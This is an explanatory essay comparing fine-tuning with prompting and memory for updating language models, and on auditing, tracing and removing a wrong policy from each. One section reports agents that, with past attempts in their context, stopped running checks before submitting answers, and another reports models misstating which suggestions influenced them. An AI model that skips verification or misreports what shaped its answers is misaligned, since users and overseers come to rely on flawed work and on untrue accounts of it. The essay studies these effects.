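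Log loss is a poor way to compare the two routes here, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights while prompting changes its input. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested whether each model could tell correct strings from strings with one mistake, such as an added or missing digit. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

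After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for instance), every model scored above 0.99. Results from prompting varied much more. With up to 32 strings, the most that fit in every model's context, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. When models of about 7 billion parameters received the same number of strings by both routes, fine-tuning usually did better, and its lead grew with the number of strings, though prompting came close in three of these models.

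Ghosh and colleagues also tested repeating the examples in both routes. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 passes over the strings and often took many passes to reach its best score. Repeating strings in the prompt made the results worse, because the copies took up space that new strings could have used.

These conditions favour gradient training. The gradient formula doesn't account for order or reliability, but this does little harm here because the strings, unlike a press release from Harwick, are exchangeable, numerous and all known to be correct.

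Fine-tuning lost its lead when the test language differed from the one the model had learned. Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar. The two routes then did about equally well, and did well only when a single rule had changed. On MNLI, a set of English questions about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar material too. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the different result to problems with MNLI, which may have been in the models' original training data and has no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar questions. That is plausible, but the reason could also be that English offers more shared structure to generalise from than strings of digits do.

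Lampinen and colleagues found that the number of examples had a similar effect when they taught Gemini an invented version of calculus, in which, for example, the "derivatoid" of bˣ is xᵇ. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with only a few worked examples. Adding more hardly changed the results of prompting, while fine-tuning kept improving.

### Facts and tasks that change

A deployed model has to keep learning new things while some of what it learned earlier goes out of date. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods for handling this problem, using Qwen3-8B in most experiments. Two of the methods change only the prompt. GEPA uses a language model to rewrite the instructions based on past failures, and keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains a set of notes called a playbook. The other methods include ordinary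 fine-tuning, two self-distillation methods (SDFT and SDPO), cartridges, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

In the first setting, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology. GEPA raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40% while being applied to them, but nearly all of this gain disappeared once it was applied to biology. Only SDFT ended at or above the original model's score on all three subjects. SDPO ended above it on finance and biology. Cartridges barely improved the score on any subject. Each subject had its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been a model using the instructions for the wrong subject.

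The second setting is closest to the Harwick example. Harrington and colleagues collected facts that had changed from one monthly copy of Wikipedia to the next, using four copies from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, they updated the model with 500 changed facts, then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same. A score of 1 means that every answer shared enough words with the correct one.

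GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that train weights. On changed facts it averaged 1.6 points above the original model and was 6.2 points above it at the second stage, without a matching loss on unchanged facts. Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the original model.

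SDFT's difficulty with changed facts is probably partly due to Harrington and colleagues' setup. They used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student towards its old answers. This helps when those answers are still correct, but makes it harder to learn a changed fact, such as that Harwick has a new director. In Shenfeld and colleagues' original method, the teacher's prompt contains new material that can override its old answers.

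Many of the supposed changes in the data were also only matters of formatting. Harrington and colleagues made a version that kept only real changes and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. With this version, neither SDFT nor SDPO did much harm to unchanged facts. At the last stage, GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model, while the model learned almost nothing from ordinary fine-tuning or SDFT. On 50 questions, a difference of 0.05 amounts to two or three questions. If the 50 test facts were not among the 500 training facts, no weight update could have taught the model their answers, and the scores would be a poor measure of learning. The results are therefore only weak evidence that reinforcement learning is the best way to train a model on changed facts.

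In the third setting, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year after another, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The reports contain very little information about short-term price changes, so a sensible learner should change its beliefs slowly. GRPO and GEPA became less accurate on later years. GRPO rewards a correct prediction even if it was correct by luck. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 0.62, and cartridges stayed between 0.55 and 0.58. Each year had only 50 test reports, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points for a single year, so even 0.62 on one year's reports would be less than two standard errors above chance.

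These settings call for different updates. A changed fact should replace an old belief at once, but one share price should hardly affect a belief. A Bayesian with a suitable model of how the world changes would get both updates from the likelihoods. The methods in the comparison have no such model, so each does well where its usual way of updating happens to suit the problem. The weight-training methods also took only about 16 gradient steps at each stage, far fewer than in most of the other experiments here.

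### Learning from experience on the job

Agents are models that do tasks by taking actions, such as running code or searching a database, and they can learn from their own attempts. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of learning from these attempts, using Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks. The tasks came from four environments: a code library with bugs to fix, a set of apps for files and payments, a simulated laboratory, and a financial database with faulty queries.

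The agent worked on the tasks one at a time, making two or three rounds of 16 attempts at each. The score counted only the first round, before the agent had learned anything from that task, so it measured how much earlier tasks had helped. Learning through the context meant keeping complete records of earlier attempts, including the agent's actions, results and grade. Learning through the weights meant training a LoRA adapter with either GRPO or SDPO.

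Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts in a GRPO round succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward, which gives 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the differences are all zero and the round provides no training signal. SDPO instead trains the agent to match the predictions it makes when its prompt includes a successful attempt or feedback.

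The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five orderings of the tasks. The records come from the best context policy, which added one successful attempt per task until the space was full.

| Method | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
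| Records in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Records and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Records and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

The context accounted for most of the improvement. The worst of the four context policies reached 43.5%, well above GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to the best policy gained another 2.2 points, but the standard errors of the two results are 1.0 and 1.3 points, so that gain could be partly luck. The evidence that GRPO helps is stronger for a policy that also kept records of failed attempts, where it added 6.3 points and improved results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. GRPO raised the average under every context policy, while SDPO raised it under two and lowered it under the other two.

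The comparison isn't exact, because SDPO used 48 attempts at each task and took three gradient steps, while GRPO used 32 attempts and took eight. It also covers only these particular training recipes, and a better-tuned version of SDPO might do better.

### Why records led agents to skip checks

With records in its context, the agent worked faster because it searched the code less often, looked around the laboratory less and almost stopped consulting the documentation for the apps. This carried little risk, since a command that worked before will usually work the same way again. But the agent also began to submit answers to the database tasks without first running a query to check them. In one final task, it submitted immediately in all 16 attempts, whereas the agent without records always ran a query first.

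Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the agent applied a shortcut too broadly. The records contain facts about the environment, which stay true from task to task, but they also serve as examples of how to behave. A language model predicts how a text will continue, so a context full of attempts that go straight to the answer makes another such attempt more likely. The software could have made this worse by keeping at most the best attempt from each round. An attempt that skipped a check and still succeeded could stay in the context, while most of those that skipped it and failed would not. A Bayesian who knew about this selection would not conclude from the surviving records that checks were unnecessary.

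Adding GRPO restored many of the checks while keeping the faster searches. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, or $29.75 each. In an attempt with records alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without checking. In an attempt with records and GRPO, it calculated the right amount and reread the payment requests before finishing. Overall, adding GRPO raised the number of successful attempts from 10 of 16 to all 16, and the share of attempts that included a final check from 6% to 44%.

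Reinforcement learning can have this effect because it scores what the agent does with the records in its context. If the agent fails more often when it skips a query than when it runs one, training makes skipping less likely. SDPO might not correct the habit, because its teacher also learns from an example in its prompt and could copy the same shortcut.

The experiment doesn't prove that the checks caused the better results. In one order-counting task, the agent trained with GRPO ran a query in every attempt and succeeded in 2 of 16, while the agent trained with SDPO never ran one and succeeded in 6 of 16. A query that returns a number doesn't help much if the agent has misunderstood the question. The model also ran with written reasoning turned off, and it might have checked more if it had reasoned first.

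Mirtaheri and colleagues then removed either the records or the adapter from some of the trained agents and gave them the same tasks again. In one test on the code library, an agent with both solved 43.8% of the tasks, one with only the adapter solved 32.1%, and one with only the records solved 23.6%. On the app tasks, agents with only the adapter did worse than the original model. Some of what training had stored in the weights was therefore useful only together with the records that had been in the context during training. Records from other environments helped the agent fix code but made it worse at using the apps.

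Fast-Slow Training, which Tiwari and colleagues proposed in May 2026, also adapts the prompt and the weights together. The prompt is the fast part, because the model can use a lesson in it on the next task, and the weights are the slow part. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite it among systems whose results suggest that the two routes complement each other, but argue that these results don't show how much each route contributes when an agent learns from its own work.

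Harrington and colleagues also tested agents in an email program, on chains of tasks in which each step depended on the one before. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on successful attempts by larger models raised its rate from zero to 40.0%. The models and the information differed, so these results don't show which route is better. Both success rates fell as the chains got longer, and the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

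### Whether a prompt can teach a deep new field

Most of these experiments add fairly little to what a model already knows, so they don't show whether a prompt could teach a whole new field to a model with fixed weights. If a prompt can't, Amodei's hope that broad training and in-context learning will be enough applies only to work close to the training data.

Suppose a model were trained only on text that predates linear algebra, then given a modern textbook on the subject in its prompt. To understand eigenvectors, the model would first have to understand what a matrix is, and then how matrices multiply. Sceptics argue that it could never get far enough to solve new problems in the field, however many books the prompt contained.

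The argument depends on the fact that a transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only results from the layers below it. This holds even when the model looks up what it worked out at an earlier token, so a result from layer 7 is available only in layer 8 and above. If understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than there are layers, the model can't complete them while it reads. A student avoids this problem because her brain changes over a few weeks, so she comes to understand the word "matrix" at once and can spend her effort on the next idea. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to work out what a matrix is again whenever it produces a token.

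Critics of the argument reply that written reasoning removes the limit on depth. Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so a model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 60,000 successive steps. It could work out one idea, explain it in its own words, and use that explanation to work out the next. Reinforcement learning could also train it to write notes that it can easily understand later.

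The sceptics answer that these notes are only more text, which the model has to read with the same weights and number of layers as the textbook. If it can't understand any explanation of eigenvectors in one pass through those layers, writing its own won't help. Each token in the notes also conveys little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, while the model's internal state when it writes the token consists of thousands of numbers.

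The sceptics are right that a single pass has limited depth. But to show that no prompt could work, they also need to show that no set of notes could make the next step short enough to fit into one pass, which is much harder. People often make a difficult idea usable by giving it a name and a few rules, and a model can apply one rule from its notes without reconstructing all of linear algebra. However, a model that can in principle carry out any long calculation on paper might still not find useful notes in a reasonable time. The disagreement is therefore about how far a new idea can be compressed into text that the existing weights can use.

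The amount of new material a job requires also matters. A model that already knows mathematics, statistics and programming might do a great deal of research without needing anything as unfamiliar as linear algebra would be to the model in the example.

The best available test of learning from difficult new material is CL-bench, which measures what Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call context learning. (Continual Learning Bench, by Asawa and colleagues, is a different benchmark with nearly the same short name.) Experts wrote 500 contexts containing invented, altered or very obscure material, such as the laws of a fictional country or a new programming language. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens and contain everything a model needs to solve the 1,899 tasks. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of them.

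Ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks when given the context. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% in the hardest category, which includes working out a law from experimental data. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so these scores probably underestimate current models.

Dou and colleagues found that many failures on CL-bench came from models ignoring the context, and others from trouble with long texts or instructions. Better training could reduce all of these without changing the number of layers, so the low scores don't confirm the sceptical argument. They also did not fine-tune models on the same material, so the benchmark gives no reason to think that fine-tuning would do better.

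Two experiments give some more direct evidence that learning from the prompt depends on what the weights already contain. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar of their artificial language but replaced its digits with tokens that the model had rarely seen in its original training. Learning from the prompt became much worse, while fine-tuning still worked well. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names in the celebrity test with nonsense words, the model's accuracy from the prompt fell sharply from an almost perfect level. Because these tests involve unfamiliar words rather than deep ideas, they support the weaker claim that a model learns less well from new material in its prompt when its weights have no good representation of the material's parts.

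Fine-tuning on a single textbook might not work either, since Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of varied documents to make a model apply one false fact about baking. To teach a model a whole field through its weights, a developer would probably need many explanations, worked problems and corrections written by someone who already understands the field.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they test different things. The celebrity test requires a conclusion that no training sentence contains in the required form, so it exposes a weakness of gradient steps. The artificial language tests the model on more of what it has already seen, and gradient steps directly improve performance on that. In the agent experiments, the model can use a record of the right command immediately, so the context has a large advantage. Mirtaheri and colleagues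 also mention a study by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates did better than prompting at following adversarial instructions.

The amount of data matters for a similar reason. A prompt works with very few examples because the model can connect them with what it already knows. Fine-tuning needs more examples, as it did in Shen and colleagues' news test, but it isn't limited by the length of the context. The database environment had about twice as many tasks as any other, and there GRPO alone slightly outperformed the best context policy, 33.1% to 32.7%.

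Larger models generally use prompts better. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version of the same model, prompting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some questions, including the syllogisms. Fine-tuning with the added conclusions still did well. Size is only part of the explanation, since Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model learned the artificial language from its prompt better than the 12-billion-parameter one. Ghosh and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters and used models without instruction training, so their results may be weak evidence of how well a leading commercial model would do with the same strings in its prompt.

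Researchers also put very different amounts of effort into each route. Ghosh and colleagues note that some earlier studies in which prompting won had fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the data. Other studies favoured fine-tuning by giving it more examples or a different model. Ghosh and colleagues chose the best of up to 50 passes but did not search widely for the best learning rate, so their fine-tuning results could probably improve. Prompting results also depend on settings. Mirtaheri and colleagues got 43.5% with one context policy and 49.4% with another.

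Researchers can also disagree about whether the two routes received the same information. When Lampinen and colleagues trained Gemini on conclusions that a model had written from the original statements, fine-tuning overtook prompting on many tests. The facts were the same, but part of the reasoning had been done before training began. A prompted model does this reasoning each time it answers, so the two routes can use very different amounts of computation even when they are given the same facts.

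## What can be inspected, traced and undone on each route

Suppose Harwick Pumps uses a language model to answer its customers' questions. In May an employee adds a rejected draft of the returns policy, which gives customers 90 days to send back a pump. The real limit is 30 days. In June someone notices that the assistant has been promising 90 days, and Harwick hires an auditor.

She has to find out what Harwick added, trace the wrong answers to their source, remove the draft and confirm that nothing else has changed. How hard this is depends on whether Harwick fine-tuned the model on its policies or keeps them in a database that the assistant searches.

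### Finding what the company added

If the policies are in a database, the auditor can list the documents by date and find the draft within minutes. To know what the model read before a particular answer, she also needs a log of the model's version and the full text of each prompt, because someone may have edited a document since. Some memory systems keep old versions for this purpose. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, Kumiho, which stores every revision permanently and marks the current one with a movable tag. Normal searches skip outdated revisions.

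The auditor's work also depends on how much text each prompt contains. *Panini* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) converts documents into linked questions and answers and retrieves only a short chain of them. Its prompts contain 320 tokens of retrieved text on average, compared with 705 for a standard search and 32,746 for the system in the comparison that uses the most. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues argue that people can audit, edit or remove this memory separately from the model, whereas training mixes new knowledge with skills and safety behaviour in the same weights. They give this as a reason for their design but did not measure it.

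A model writes the questions and answers in Panini, so an auditor would have to check them against the original documents. Many agents have the same problem, because a model writes their memories and later writes further memories from those. In a test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), 2,795 turns of conversation led to 967 such memories. Harwick's assistant might have noted "Customers have 90 days to return a pump" without recording that the number came from an unapproved draft. The auditor could read the note but would find nothing in it to make her doubt the number. A customer could also introduce an error by claiming that a colleague had promised 90 days, if the assistant saved the claim as a fact.

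If Harwick fine-tuned the model and kept the training files, she can search those for "90 days" just as easily. The files show which texts the model trained on, but not how well it learned them or whether they affected its other answers. If Harwick lost the files, or bought the model from someone else, she has only the weights.

In that case she can compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and calculated

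δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

for each of the first five tokens, using a layer in the middle of the network. If fine-tuning shifts the activations in the same direction whatever the text is about, the shift survives the averaging, while differences specific to one text tend to cancel out.

They interpreted δ by inserting it into the model to see which tokens became probable, and by adding it to the activations while the model generated text. One model trained on false facts about baking then responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a "Cake Baking Method".

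Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. Other agents could only chat with the models. The table shows how often each agent identified the broad subject and how often it also identified most of the details.

| Agent | Broad subject | Most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
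| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The auditor would therefore probably learn that someone had trained the model on returns policies, but she might not learn that one of them gave the wrong number of days.

The trace is also easy to remove. Minder and colleagues think it comes from overfitting to a subject that all the training texts share. When they mixed the false documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues used the same mixture to stop false facts from leaking into unrelated answers, so a developer who does this may remove the trace unintentionally. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace.

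### Tracing an answer through the context

The auditor looks at one answer in which the assistant promised a customer 90 days. If the draft was in the prompt, she can delete the draft and ask the question again.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a general method called context attribution. The paper distinguishes a source that causes an answer from a source that supports it. If the assistant misread "We settle complaints within 90 days" as a returns policy, that sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it. A citation the model writes might point to neither kind of source.

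Their method deletes random sets of sentences from the prompt, measures the probability p of the original answer each time, and fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the fitted wᵢ is the sentence's score. Suppose the answer "90 days" has probability 0.90 with the draft in the prompt and 0.02 without it. Removing the draft lowers the left-hand side from 2.2 to −3.9, so the draft gets a score of about 6.1.

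Deleting random sets of texts works better than deleting one at a time when the prompt contains copies. If a help page repeats the 90 days from the draft, deleting either text alone changes nothing, so single deletions would miss the influence of both. The formula gives each text a score of about 3 when it is applied to all four combinations of keeping or deleting them.

Usually only a few sentences matter, so ContextCite can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite on three collections of questions and news articles. With Llama 3 8B, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of deletions was between 0.87 and 0.97.

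Trinh and colleagues' main finding is that if the model's weights already contain a fact, deleting the passage that states it has little effect, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and gave them questions with six passages each, three from the training texts and three from texts the models had never seen. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56.

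They also used the scores to predict whether the weights already contained each passage's content. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of the methods was designed for this, so the result mainly shows that their scores can't be reused for it. If Harwick fine-tuned the model on the draft and also stored the draft in the database, a score near zero could mean that the draft was irrelevant or that the model had memorised it.

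*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct method, a classifier that reads the model's activations. When an irrelevant passage accompanied a fact the model knew, the classifier attributed 92% of answers to the weights. When either source would have been enough, it attributed 87.1% to the context. This is compatible with the low scores that Trinh and colleagues found, because a model can take an answer from a passage and still give the same answer without it. Deletion measures whether the answer depends on the passage, which Harwick needs to know before it withdraws the draft.

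The auditor could also ask the assistant what it relied on, but the reply would be poor evidence. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading commercial models on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion but at most once in four attempts without it. Nine models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The average of each model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on uninfluential ones was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50.

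Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on labels from such deletions, which raised their scores on a smaller test to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to mention the influence in its reasoning did not help in the same way, as the model scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part a customer sees.

Tracing is harder in long conversations. If the assistant read the draft on Monday, summarised it on Tuesday and answered from the summary on Wednesday, the deletion test leads the auditor only to the summary. She then has to repeat the test on the prompt the assistant used to write the summary. *Tokengeist* (2026) automates this process. For all four models tested, tracing one step at a time was more accurate on every measure than a single test on the whole conversation.

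### Tracing an answer through the weights

On the weights route, the equivalent test is to train the model again without the draft and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document would take one training run per document. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of text A on answer B = ∇loss(B) · H⁻¹∇loss(A)

Without H⁻¹, this expression is the product of slopes that determines how a training step on one text affects another. H is a table of the curvatures of the training loss, and multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the other training data.

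For a coin, the estimate is nearly exact. After twenty heads in forty tosses, the Bayesian prediction is 0.5 and the curvature, including the uniform prior, is 10.5. Each head contributes a slope of 0.5, so removing one should lower θ by 0.5/10.5, or 0.048, which lowers the prediction to 0.488. Recomputing the prediction without that toss gives 20/41, also 0.488.

Networks rarely meet the conditions for this calculation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) states that training must have reached a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and H for a large model is too big to calculate, so researchers use rough approximations. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as the trained model's response to giving a text slightly more weight, rather than as a direct prediction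 of what retraining would do.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the texts a model learned from. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. This showed which abilities the models had learned from those sentences. The texts with the highest scores were relevant on average but often did not contain the fact or pattern itself.

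Sindlinger and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues, who found that an ordinary keyword search was better than their influence method at finding texts that state a fact. They also cite Ruis and colleagues, who studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. But a text found by keyword search may support an answer without having caused it. Copies can also distort influence scores. If Harwick trained the model on a thousand rewritten versions of the draft, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each could get a low influence score even though together they taught the model the wrong limit.

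### Removing the draft from a database

A Bayesian can remove a piece of evidence exactly. If she has seen HHTT and learns that the first toss never happened, she subtracts it from her counts and predicts heads with probability 2/5, the same as if she had seen only HTT. The gradient learner can't do this by subtracting its first step. That step raised θ by 0.50, and subtracting that amount at the end lowers the prediction from 0.41 to 0.29, but a learner that had never seen the toss would predict 0.36. Subtraction fails because the learner calculated its later steps from a value of θ that the first step had already changed.

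Deleting a passage from the prompt resembles a Bayesian subtracting a piece of evidence, because the model answers from the text that remains. But it is difficult to find all the text that came from the deleted passage. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) told an agent a secret code, copied the conversation into a summary and then deleted the original record. When asked for the code, Qwen2.5-7B gave it exactly in about two thirds of cases, and never in matched runs where it had not been told the code.

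Searching for exact copies would not have been enough. When Saleh and colleagues stored the parts of the code in separate records, along with a rule for combining them, three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the original record reduced the reconstruction rate to zero, but the software had a complete list of those summaries. They also tried a filter that stopped the agent from saving the exact code again, but it could not remove copies already in memory.

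*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) similarly reports that deleting only the original record had no measurable effect on what the agent could recover from its summaries. Three other methods each worked: rewriting the summary from the remaining records, deleting the summary, or replacing it with a note that something had been removed.

Few existing systems do this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that most methods of forgetting only lower an old record's priority, so the right question can still retrieve it. A system that appears to delete a record may also keep its text. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a popular memory tool, copies deleted memories into a history table. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) and *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) propose recording which text each memory came from, so that when the text is deleted,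 everything derived from it can be deleted too.

Harwick also has a reason not to erase everything. A note that says "We told Ms Bell on 3 June that she has 90 days" is true, and staff will need it when she returns her pump in August. The company needs to stop the assistant from using the draft as a policy but keep evidence of what customers were promised. A versioned store allows both. If the draft had contained a customer's private data, Harwick might have to delete the old versions and backups too.

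### Removing the draft from the weights

The most reliable way to remove the draft from a fine-tuned model is to go back to a copy from before May and repeat the later training without the draft. This requires the old copy and all the other training data. Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result by training the current model to stop giving the unwanted information while keeping the rest.

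Reversing the gradient steps is not enough. Training that makes the draft less probable has no natural stopping point and can damage other knowledge, so unlearning methods add a term to protect that knowledge. Harwick would also have to train the model on the correct policy so that it answers "30 days".

Unlearning can also fail after it seems to have worked. Companies often compress a model before use by rounding its weights. At four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values within its block. Suppose training on the draft moved a weight from 0.24 to 0.32, and unlearning moved it back to 0.29. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, the original becomes 0.2, but the weights before and after unlearning both become 0.3, so compression cancels the unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) found that standard unlearning methods leave more than 99.9% of the weights at the same rounded values as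 before unlearning.

On a benchmark of news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that unlearned models kept about 13% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression and about 54% after it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) points out that researchers normally test the uncompressed model straight after unlearning, so they would miss this increase. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, compared seven unlearning methods and found none that combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to four-bit compression.

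Newer methods do better. *KUDA* (2026) describes one that largely kept its effect at four bits, with some loss of general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after compression, its score for remaining knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles but fell slightly on books. The auditor should therefore test the compressed model that customers will use, with questions worded in many ways.

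### Updates designed to be reversible

Harwick can avoid unlearning by planning for removal before training. For example, it can train a separate LoRA adapter for each source and stop loading an adapter if its source turns out to be wrong. This works well if each answer needs only one adapter, but many questions need several sources. Derehag found that adding up the adapters for eight documents gave much worse answers than putting the documents in the prompt.

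Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, take advantage of the rounding that defeats unlearning. They start with a model already compressed to four bits and leave its file unchanged. If a stored weight is 0.30 and the permitted values are 0.1 apart, everything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.30. They call this interval a cell and allow the update to move the weight only within it:

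weight in use = stored value + room × tanh(s × update)

The room is the distance from the stored value to the nearer edge of the cell, less a small margin, so here it is 0.049. The tanh function gives a number between −1 and 1, so training cannot move the weight out of its cell. Two thin tables, like those in a LoRA adapter, produce the update for each weight. The number s is fixed.

Anyone can check the update by rounding every weight again and comparing the results with the original file. Discarding the separate file that contains the update undoes it. Liu and colleagues used this method to teach several versions of Qwen3 and Gemma a set of real facts, and the models learned between 83% and 99% of them. Every weight they checked rounded back to its original value, except for one out of 1.4 billion in each of two long series of updates.

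Removing one update from the middle of a series is harder. Each new update starts from the weights the previous one left, so subtracting the third of six would leave three updates that the model learned on top of it. Liu and colleagues also describe giving each of several contributors a fixed share of the room, so that their combined updates stay within the cells. Harwick could then store each department's policies as a separate update. The shares keep the original file recoverable, but they don't guarantee that the combined model gives correct answers.

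### Confirming that nothing else changed

After removing the draft from the database, the auditor can compare checksums to confirm that the model file is unchanged. If a prompt never contained the draft or a note derived from it, the model performs the same calculation on the same text, so its probabilities stay the same apart from tiny differences in arithmetic between servers. If the log contains 40,000 answers and the draft affected the prompts of 312, she needs to rerun only those 312. She should also check which document the search now returns in place of the draft.

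With fine-tuning, every answer depends on the changed weights, so she has to test a sample. If she asks 1,000 unrelated questions before and after the removal and no answer gets worse, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of answers were damaged. An assistant that answers a million questions a month could still get about 3,000 of them wrong because of the change. The estimate also assumes that her questions resemble the customers' questions, but training often damages answers on subjects that nobody thought to test.

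A bounded update still needs such tests. Liu and colleagues state that the tests of the released model do not carry over to the updated one. In one series of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, fell by 13.7 points. When they forced a failed update into the cells, every weight passed the rounding check, but the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

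In her 2026 ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a fixed model. She also presents tests of the idea that reading context could make weight updates less damaging, because a model that has correctly inferred its current task could change only the weights relevant to that task. Even if this works, someone has to check that only those weights changed.

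A model can also need new tests when its weights haven't changed. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, records of past attempts led an agent to skip checks it used to run. A company that tests its assistant with an empty memory learns little about how the assistant will behave once that memory holds six months of notes.

### When the rules treat a changed model as new

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider, with legal duties of its own. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According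 to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold.

A company that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own modification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, but if the model is classed as posing systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for that class. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that any further training by that developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

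The amount of computation used to change a model is a poor guide to whether it needs new tests. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained usually began to accept a false fact after training on one to five million tokens. If the original training used ten trillion tokens, five million would take about one two-millionth of the computation. Adding the draft to a database takes no training, yet customers would get the same wrong answer. The threshold determines who has a provider's duties, and Harwick should not take it as a sign that smaller changes are safe.

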